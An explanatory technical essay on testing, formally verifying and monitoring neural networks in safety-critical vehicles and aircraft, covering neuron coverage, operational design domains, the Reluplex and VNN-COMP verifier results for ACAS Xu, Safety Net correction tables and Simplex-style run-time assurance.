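
*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that tests push above a threshold. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the units in three networks, so the measure is at least harder to satisfy than code coverage. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a small example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same activity gives 67% coverage with a threshold of zero and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

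Harel-Canada and colleagues then checked whether raising coverage helps find faults. They generated 2,095 sets of test images for eight networks, two of which steered a car, and used an algorithm that deliberately activated more units. Only 2 of the 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

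Earlier studies had looked more promising, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that their tools, which also searched for adversarial examples, probably found faults through that search rather than through higher coverage. A coverage measure modelled on MC/DC did no better. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), its correlation with the share of adversarial images across 200 test sets was −0.54.

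Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by adversarial examples. A test set made up entirely of adversarial images may find many errors while leaving ordinary driving untested, so a sound coverage measure could give it a low score. This weakens some of the negative results, but neuron coverage has also done badly on other criteria. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found no significant link between neuron coverage and the network's Lipschitz constant.

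Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 19 empirical studies and found that coverage was mostly only weakly linked to errors, robustness or fairness. The best results came from surprise coverage, which compares the network's internal response to a test with its responses to the training data. This measure rose with the number of errors in a test set but barely changed with the number of kinds of object in the set.

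However, *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) found that combinatorial coverage did correlate with errors on ordinary images of handwritten digits, although recognizing digits is a much simpler task than driving.

A newer measure, NLC, drops the threshold and uses the spread of the units' outputs. Kim and colleagues show that adding tests can lower NLC. If two tests give a unit outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then varies with the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot tell when to stop. No measure of this kind yet gives regulators a figure they could require, the way aviation requires structural coverage.

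### Covering the operational design domain

Another approach is to measure coverage of the conditions in which the component has to work. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, part of its guidance on autonomous systems, calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario. One scenario might be a car cutting in on a motorway, with a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of up to 15 metres per second. A test with a gap of 30 metres would count as covering the scenario but reveal little about a gap of 6 metres, so a useful measure also accounts for how well the tests cover each range and the combinations of ranges.

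In aviation, EASA asks developers to define an ODD for the learned component in finer detail than the operating conditions of the whole system. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that developers use the ranges and distributions in this ODD to check whether their data are complete and representative. For example, the operating conditions for a landing system might specify daylight and a minimum visibility, while the ODD for its camera network would also need the angle of the sun and the amount of glare. EASA does not prescribe a method for finding these details.

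Experts may not know which conditions occur together, such as which speeds go with which heights. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, therefore derive the ODD from recordings. Their program scores how close a new state is to each recorded one, from 0 to 1, then combines these scores αᵢ into

α = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ)

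If two recorded states are nearby, with scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and the rest are far away, α is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The new state belongs to the ODD if α reaches a threshold, which developers set using held-out recordings.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on data for an aircraft collision avoidance system whose true ODD they already knew. With a threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of states like those recorded, more than 99% of the states the program accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the valid states for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the ODD.

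The method excludes gaps in the data better than an outer boundary drawn around all of it. When the researchers removed one region from the vertical data, the outer boundary included 55% of test points from that region, compared with 4% for their method. Adding examples labelled as outside the ODD cut the method's figure to about 0.6%.

A derived ODD shows where the data are dense, not where the system is safe. A dangerous condition in the recordings stays in the ODD unless someone removes it, and a safe condition that nobody recorded stays out. The researchers also did not test how the method performs when conditions in use differ from those in the recordings.

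### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulators let testers try situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on a road. Testers can also use the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the tester can vary the pedestrian's speed, the timing and the angle of the sun. A search program runs 100 random versions, keeps the ten in which the car came closest to the pedestrian, changes them slightly and runs them again. After many rounds, it may find a collision that random testing would almost never produce.

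The evidence for adaptive search is mixed. Among the studies that NIST lists, Abdessalem and colleagues (2018) used an improved search on an industrial vision-based system and found 78% more distinct critical scenarios than with a simpler search. But when Klück and colleagues (2023) compared several methods on automated driving functions, only tests covering every three-way combination found every type of fault in every experiment. Adaptive search needs a warning sign that grows stronger as the system gets closer to failure, such as a shrinking gap. A detector that works perfectly up to one particular setting and then fails completely gives no such warning. The two methods can be combined by running a covering array first and then searching around its worst results.

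People also have to check what a search finds. Guo and colleagues describe a study in which test generators often changed images so much that the original labels were no longer correct. A detector that misses the pedestrian in such an image may not have made a mistake.

Testers also have to weight each search result by how often its conditions occur in use, because the program deliberately selects conditions likely to cause failures. If half the tests are in fog, which occurs on 1% of trips, and the car fails in 2% of the foggy tests and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 0.02%. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

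### Testing the simulator

Engineers check a simulator by repeating real tests in it. They can compare braking distances on a test track with simulated ones, or record a real street, rebuild it in the simulator and run the network on both versions. The network should make the same mistakes on both, which matters more than whether the pictures look alike to a person.

A disagreement between the simulator and reality is dangerous when the system passes in the simulator but fails in reality. Such disagreements are hard to rule out because good systems rarely fail in real tests. Suppose a car fails ten independent track tests and the simulator reproduces all ten failures. The simulator could still miss up to 26% of real failures, at 95% confidence. Engineers can make a system fail more often by degrading it, such as by dirtying the camera lens, but they must then argue that the simulator would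 be equally accurate for ordinary failures.

Some values in a simulator are uncertain, such as the friction of a wet road or the amount of camera noise. Engineers can vary these within plausible limits and see whether the car still passes. If a small change in assumed friction turns a pass into a collision, the pass is weak evidence that the car is safe.

All these checks apply only to conditions for which engineers have real measurements. A simulator that matches reality on dry roads may be inaccurate in snow, where tyres behave differently and flakes scatter light into the camera. Testers rely on simulation most for rare and dangerous situations, which have the fewest real tests to compare it with.

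### Estimating the rate of surprises

A simulator also contains only the objects and behaviour that someone built into it. Real operation produces others, and engineers can estimate how often from the surprises they have already had. Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and engineers have sorted them into kinds, such as "mattress on the road". The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next event will be of a new kind as

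n₁ / N

where N is the number of events and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If there are 40 such kinds, the chance is 0.4%. The reasoning is that if engineers removed one event at random from the log, it would look new to them only if it were the sole example of its kind, and 40 of the 10,000 events are.

If the fleet took 50,000 hours to log these events, it should meet a new kind of event about once every 1,250 hours. More driving lowers this rate, but often slowly. If the second most common kind is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on, driving 100 times as long lowers the rate only about tenfold.

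The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. If they count all animals as one kind, a kangaroo won't count as new in a log full of deer, even though the car may handle it badly. The estimate is also reliable only if future events come from the same mix of places and seasons as the logged ones, and if the car records an event even when its detector doesn't flag it as unusual. It doesn't measure how dangerous the next new kind of event will be.

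### Tests that share the training data's gaps

The University of York requires developers to keep test data separate from training data, which they usually do by holding back a random part of one large collection. But if the cars that collected the data never drove in snow, neither part contains images of snow. Suppose the network gets 1% of the test images wrong but would get 30% of snowy images wrong, and 5% of the images it processes in use are snowy. Its real error rate is then about 2.5%, and no random split of the original data would reveal the difference.

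The training and test data can also share labelling faults. If the labels in both leave out wheelchair users, a network that fails to detect them is still scored as correct. A more independent test set would come from different vehicles, places and seasons, with labels from people who did not help prepare the training data.

Testers can look for some of the gaps before the system enters service. NIST (2024) advises them to look for problems in the combinations of conditions missing from the data. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, use a similar idea to predict how a model trained on one dataset will perform on another. If the training data lack 300 of the 3,000 pairs of settings in a new city, a tenth of the city's pairs are new to the network, and testers know which to try first.

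## What can be proved about a neural network's outputs?

A test checks one input, whereas formal verification can prove mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a range. Engineers supply the network's weights, the range of inputs, and the property that the outputs must have. A program called a verifier then searches for an input that breaks the property. It may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time. The verifier treats the weights as plain numbers, so nobody has to understand what they mean.

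### A proof in two cases

A network with two units is enough to show how such a proof works. Both units replace a negative total with zero, a function that engineers call ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". The network takes one input x, between −1 and 1, and computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the output must never exceed 1.5. Tests at x = 0.3 and x = −0.8 give 0.3 and 0.8, both within the limit, but infinitely many inputs remain untested.

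The simplest proof method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. It doesn't disprove it either, because no x gives an output of 2. The method adds the two units' maximum values, although the first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1.

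Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. When x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x, so y is at most 1. When x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the first outputs x, so y is at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, which proves that y never exceeds 1 within it.

### Keeping the number of cases down

In each case, every unit is either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off. The network is then a linear formula, which standard methods handle quickly. But each unit can double the number of cases, so n units can produce 2^n of them. For 300 units, that is the figure of about 10^90 mentioned earlier.

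Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that a fast method for verifying every ReLU network is unlikely to exist. They showed how to encode any 3-SAT problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, as a ReLU network, so that finding a counterexample solves the puzzle. Nobody knows a method that solves all such puzzles quickly, so every known verifier will take too long on some networks.

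Most networks are easier than that, because bounds settle many units without a split. If a unit's total lies between 0.2 and 3 for every input in the range, the unit is always on. One split can also settle other units, as the split at x = 0 settled both units in the example. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

Verifiers can also use better bounds. Instead of two fixed numbers, they can limit each unit's output with a straight line. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins its two end points, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

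y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, so the proof needs no split. This method is called linear bound propagation. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs build up from layer to layer, and the final bound may be too loose. The verifier then splits one unit and calculates new bounds for each half, where the lines fit more closely. It stops splitting a half as soon as the bounds prove the property there, which can remove an enormous number of cases at once. Computer scientists call this combination branch and bound.

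### Collision avoidance, from table to network

Much of the early work on verifying networks used aircraft collision avoidance, where the networks are small and people can say what the right answer is. Large airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its planned successor, ACAS X, has several versions, including ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS Xu can also advise turns.

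The designers of ACAS X described mathematically how two aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable a collision or a needless alert would be, rather than writing a rule for each kind of encounter. A program then calculated a score for every possible advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a lookup table. In flight, the computer looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

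The table is too big for an aircraft's onboard computer to store. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. A table for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu takes more than 2 gigabytes even when it keeps only about one entry in 180, and a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen trained neural networks to approximate the table, and reported in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that the networks performed as well as the table in simulation.

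Katz and colleagues worked with an early prototype made up of 45 such networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

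Unlike a table, a network also produces scores for situations between the entries, where it could give a wrong advisory. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors in situations that were not simulated. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties and built a verifier, called Reluplex, to check them. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output to differ from the value its input determines, repairs these mismatches one by one, and splits a unit into two cases only after it has needed five repairs.

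| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays within a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| 2. For the same intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. For an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
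| 5. For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| 8. With large vertical separation after a "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

Reluplex proved the other four properties on every network it checked. For property 1, it needed about 37,000 splits per network, compared with 10^90 possible cases.

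The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, the researchers decided that the 35 networks were behaving acceptably, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the mistake was in the property. Formal verification, like DO-178C, depends on correct requirements.

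Some of the proofs also cover very little of a network's input range. Property 3 covers only situations in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost dead ahead, and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet in less than a second. These situations make up about one forty-millionth of the range's volume. Property 7 covers the entire range of one network, and Reluplex could not finish checking it. None of the ten properties is a guarantee that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision.

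### The 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. Researchers compare them in a yearly competition, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented computers of equal cost, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

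The collision avoidance networks are now an easy test. Three tools solved all 186 problems, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Where Reluplex could prove property 1, it took an average of 2.7 hours per network. In 2026 a French tool called PyRAT, running on newer hardware, proved it for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds, not counting start-up time.

| Task | Weights and offsets per network | Numbers in the input | Problems | Winner's proofs | Winner's counterexamples |
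|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
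| Larger photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 123 of 200 for transformers with fewer than 80,000 weights. In some of the VGG-16 problems only a single pixel changes, so most units probably stay on or stay off. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also contain functions that are harder to enclose between straight lines than ReLU.

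These counts do not measure the networks' reliability. For several image tasks, the people who proposed the problems removed those that a basic method could prove, and for the transformers they also removed those with an easily found counterexample. The traffic sign results are still discouraging for road use, because the winner proved none of the 45 properties and found slightly altered images that broke 36 of them.

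Developers can make proofs easier by training a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. The competition included some of the best networks trained this way, which sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0%, a verifier could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every pixel value changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Training the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 levels gave proofs for 35.5% of images and reduced accuracy to 57.2%, a drop that would be hard to accept in a pedestrian detector.

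Verifiers are programs too, and they contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. An unfinished tool with a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples gave the most wrong answers, 955, but the tool that finished fourth overall gave 94. The scoring system can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the transformer task, ACT, which came tenth overall, returned proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. It received full marks because no other tool produced a counterexample. But the task's designers warn that the task may not expose false proofs, because they removed most of the problems that have counterexamples.

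One remedy is to make the verifier write out its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check each step. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker. This matters more as verifiers become harder to review. Two researchers spent two months having an AI system, Claude Code, write Vibecheck, which came second in the competition without a recorded wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory written proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

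### Storing the network's mistakes

The ten Reluplex properties restrict the networks only in selected regions. Collision avoidance allows a much stronger requirement, that the network give the same advisory as the table everywhere. Christensen and colleagues achieve this at every table entry with a design called a Safety Net. They train a network on the table, run it on every entry, and store the right advisory in a second, smaller table wherever the network gives the wrong one. In flight, the computer checks this correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

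The combined system therefore matches the original table at every entry, however inaccurate the network is, and a less accurate network only makes the correction table larger.

The researchers built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. HCAS has 40 networks, each covering a grid of 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, or 53,792 points. VCAS has nine networks with about 4.05 million points each. On a single workstation, training took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

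| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Points left for the correction table | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

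In this design, the training data are the specification. Christensen and colleagues used the whole table for both training and testing, and they wanted the network to memorise it, because the grid contains no unseen inputs. The data are enough here because they give the required answer at every grid point, whereas Tambon and colleagues argue that the specification of a learned system has to include its data and learning process as well as its code. Engineers can therefore count the network's errors exactly instead of bounding them statistically. This is possible only because a program calculated the whole table from a mathematical model, and nobody can calculate a complete table for inputs such as street scenes.

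The Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS take more memory than a plain list of the best advisories would. Christensen and colleagues report savings by comparing their totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS X would need, which makes HCAS about 860 times smaller and VCAS about 18 times smaller. But HCAS and VCAS have far smaller tables than ACAS X. A Safety Net outputs only the best advisory for a grid point, so a list with one byte per grid point would do the same job in about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The researchers estimate that a more compact correction table would bring VCAS down to about 20 MiB, but a list that packs two advisories into each byte would still be slightly smaller.

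Only the full system could produce a real saving, and nobody has yet built it this way. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, whereas the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable grid for ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, and they expect its Safety Net to be much larger.

There may be better ways to compress such a table than a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) proposes using binary decision diagrams, which need no training. A binary decision diagram turns a table into a series of yes-no questions and stores identical branches only once, which saves memory without changing any answer. If the diagram fits on the aircraft's computer, engineers have no learned component to verify.

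The proof for Safety Nets also covers only the grid points, and real aircraft are almost never exactly on one. The system rounds the situation to the nearest point, whereas the original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points. HCAS's 41 bearings are 9 degrees apart on average, so rounding can shift a bearing by about 4.5 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that moves the intruder's assumed position by nearly 800 feet, and the check does not prove that the advisory is right for the real position.

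An earlier Safety Net did cover the space between grid points. Christensen and colleagues describe how Damour and colleagues (2021) divided the input range into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers, including Reluplex, to check the network over each whole box. If the verifiers could not confirm that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, the system used the correction table there. The networks agreed with the table about 95% of the time. Checking whole boxes gives a stronger guarantee than checking only grid points, but Damour and colleagues did so for only one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time input.

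### The same weights on another computer

Many proofs treat a network's sums as exact, but computers round them. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, because the format has no room for the last digit. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A graphics processor and a flight computer may add up a unit's inputs in different orders and so produce slightly different outputs from the same weights. This usually doesn't affect the advisory, but it can when two scores are nearly equal.

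Verifiers also round their own calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee correct results. The competition's organisers had trouble deciding what counts as a counterexample. They now run each one through a fixed version of a standard program, with a separate category for those that break the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues accept that in borderline cases the verdict still depends on the software and hardware.

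Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stronger property. Suppose they prove that the best advisory's score is always at least 0.01 better than any other. If they also show that the flight computer's scores differ from the exact ones by less than 0.005, rounding cannot change the advisory.

With a Safety Net, engineers can instead repeat the whole check on the flight computer. A lookup in VCAS took about 46 microseconds on the researchers' workstation, so checking all 36.5 million points would take about 28 minutes there, or about two days on a processor 100 times slower. Engineers should also build the correction table from the flight computer's outputs, because a table built on the workstation would lack corrections for errors that occur only on the flight computer.

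### Proving that two aircraft stay apart

Closed-loop reachability analysis can prove that a network's advisories prevent collisions by tracking both the advisories and the aircraft's motion over time. The engineer starts with a set of situations, proves which advisories the network can give for them, and calculates every position the aircraft could reach in the next second. The resulting set becomes the starting point for the following second. If no set includes a collision, no encounter that began in the first set can end in one.

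For example, suppose an aircraft is 50 to 150 feet below an intruder in level flight, and their paths will cross in ten seconds. The engineer proves that the network advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, for every situation in that range. In the engineer's model, the aircraft immediately descends at 25 to 35 feet per second. After one second, the separation is between 75 and 185 feet, and the engineer verifies the network again over this wider range. If the advisory never changes, the separation after ten seconds is between 300 and 500 feet, which proves the aircraft are safe if the required separation is 250 feet.

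The proof assumes that the pilot reacts at once. If the pilot takes five seconds, the separation may be only 175 feet, even though the mathematics is correct. Such a delay is realistic because the operating concept that Christensen and colleagues adopt for HCAS and VCAS requires pilots to judge whether an advisory is safe before they follow it.

Engineers can account for the pilot's delay by letting the modelled pilot take from zero to five seconds to respond. But every such allowance enlarges the sets of possible states. They may then include collisions that could never happen, in which case the proof fails even though the system is safe. Julian and Kochenderfer proved closed-loop properties for HCAS and VCAS in 2019. According to Christensen and colleagues, a later comparison of tools for this kind of problem found none that could both settle every case and handle large networks.

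Sometimes the model of the vehicle is also learned. One VNN-COMP task concerns the stability of a small network that flies a quadrotor drone. The designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second network trained to imitate them, which kept the mathematics simple. The winner solved all 80 problems, 68 of them with proofs, but the proofs apply only to the imitation. To extend them to the drone, someone would also have to bound how far the imitation can differ from the real motion, including in gusts of wind and with a worn propeller. Engineers can only measure that difference, although a monitor on board can watch for conditions that the model left out.

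### No formula for a pedestrian

The collision avoidance properties refer to distances, angles and speeds, which the network receives as inputs. A camera network receives only pixels, and engineers have no equivalent specification for pixels. To verify the requirement "if there is a pedestrian in the image, report one", they would need a formula that picks out every possible image of a pedestrian, including people in costumes, behind railings or lying in the road. Anyone who had that formula could use it to detect pedestrians without the network.

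Researchers usually prove a substitute called local robustness. They take an image that a person has labelled and prove that the network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a set limit. For the transformers in VNN-COMP, that limit was one brightness level out of 255. An image with 3,072 numbers has about 10^1466 variations within that limit, so the proof covers far more images than anyone could test, but they all look the same to a person. When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by much more than one level, so the proof doesn't cover the next frame of the video.

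Any mistake in the original label also carries over to the proof, so a verifier could prove that the network consistently fails to detect a person whom the annotators missed.

Some researchers define input changes in physical terms. In one VNN-COMP task, the network must recognise an indoor object while the camera moves or turns. The winner proved that the network did so in 93 of 100 problems and found counterexamples in six. However, the movements were only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

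Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In one task, where the network estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead, the generator draws a camera image from five numbers, the distance and four others that describe the rest of the scene. The verifier treats the generator and the network as one large network with five inputs. It can then check whether the estimated distance is always close to the distance used to draw the image. The winning verifier solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

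These proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce, and like a simulator, it may leave out some kinds of vehicle or weather. To extend the proofs to a real road, engineers would have to show that everything the camera might record closely resembles an image the generator can produce. They would have to use real images to show this, because a verifier has no description of the road.

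## Can a simpler, checked system keep a learned controller safe?

Engineers who cannot prove what a network will output can still limit the harm its outputs do. In run-time assurance, they place a simpler system beside the network, check that system thoroughly, and let it override the network when the vehicle gets close to danger. A run-time monitor has to catch mistakes that nobody has found, whereas the correction table in a Safety Net overrides the network only for mistakes that engineers found before the flight.

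The method suits any controller that nobody can verify, including a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to pull out. An automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responded only to the predicted collision, regardless of why the jet was diving.

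### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has an untrusted controller, a verified backup, a monitor and a switch, which repeat the same cycle many times a second:

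1. The untrusted controller, such as a neural network, requests a command.
2. The monitor works out where that command would take the vehicle by the next check.
3. If the backup could still recover from there, the switch passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the switch uses the backup's command instead.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a program that sorts lists. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, while a verified layer stops it from adding, deleting or altering any item. A simple check then goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list again.

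Steering commands are harder to check because often nobody can say which command is correct. Sha's monitor therefore rejects a command only if it might take the vehicle outside the range where the backup can keep it stable, so the monitor does not have to evaluate how well the network drives.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement with conventional software. Its normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. A secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

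### A braking example

The monitor needs an exact definition of danger. Engineers use the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can always recover. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time.

Suppose a car's backup simply brakes hard. The distance it needs to stop is

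d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and 33.3 metres while they slow it down. The car is in the safe set if it has at least 43.3 metres of clear road ahead.

Suppose a truck is standing 60 metres ahead and the network keeps commanding a speed of 20 metres per second. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car moves 2 metres between checks. At 60 metres, the monitor accepts the command because the gap will still be 58 metres at the next check. It keeps accepting until the gap is 44 metres. Another 2 metres would leave only 42, so the switch overrides the network and the car stops just short of the truck.

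The result depends on the assumed deceleration. If the road is wet and the car can manage only 3 metres per second squared, braking from 44 metres is too late, and the car hits the truck at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h). The designer could always assume a wet road, but the car would then start braking 76.7 metres from the truck, much earlier than necessary on dry roads. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor that can also trigger the switch, so the design can handle some physical failures as well as software faults.

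An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its backup must bring it to a state it can maintain, such as circling at a constant height. Engineers seldom have a formula for an aircraft's safe set, so, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state and check that the aircraft stays within its limits and reaches the circle. The prediction may be less accurate for longer manoeuvres.

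### What no longer needs proof

The vehicle starts in the safe set. At each check, the switch accepts the network's command only if the vehicle will still be in the safe set at the next check. Otherwise, the backup keeps the vehicle there. The vehicle therefore never leaves the safe set, whatever command the network outputs.

Neither step uses the network's weights or training data, so a carmaker can make this argument about a network whose supplier keeps the data secret. Hobbs and colleagues add that the proof gets no harder as the controller becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. They still want some confidence in the controller itself, and present run-time assurance as an addition to that confidence.

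Sha instead requires engineers to prove that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the backup or the switching software, that the backup always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault the designers have allowed for. The monitor also needs correct information about the vehicle and its surroundings.

The standards body ASTM has turned this design into a standard for aircraft, F3269. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) covered only unmanned aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still meant mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. It sets requirements for a safety monitor, a switch, a recovery function and an input manager for the data these parts receive. All of them must meet the design assurance level set by the aircraft's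 safety assessment.

The untrusted function does not need the usual DO-178 evidence. ASTM cites car components with a long service history and products whose source code is unavailable, and an appendix contains a worked example of an autopilot based on machine learning. The 2021 edition is also meant to let developers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. ASTM acknowledges that the design may not suit some uses.

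### Learned pilots in a fighter jet

The US Air Force has tested learned controllers with such protection on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The controllers learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early versions won all five simulated fights against human pilots, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet.

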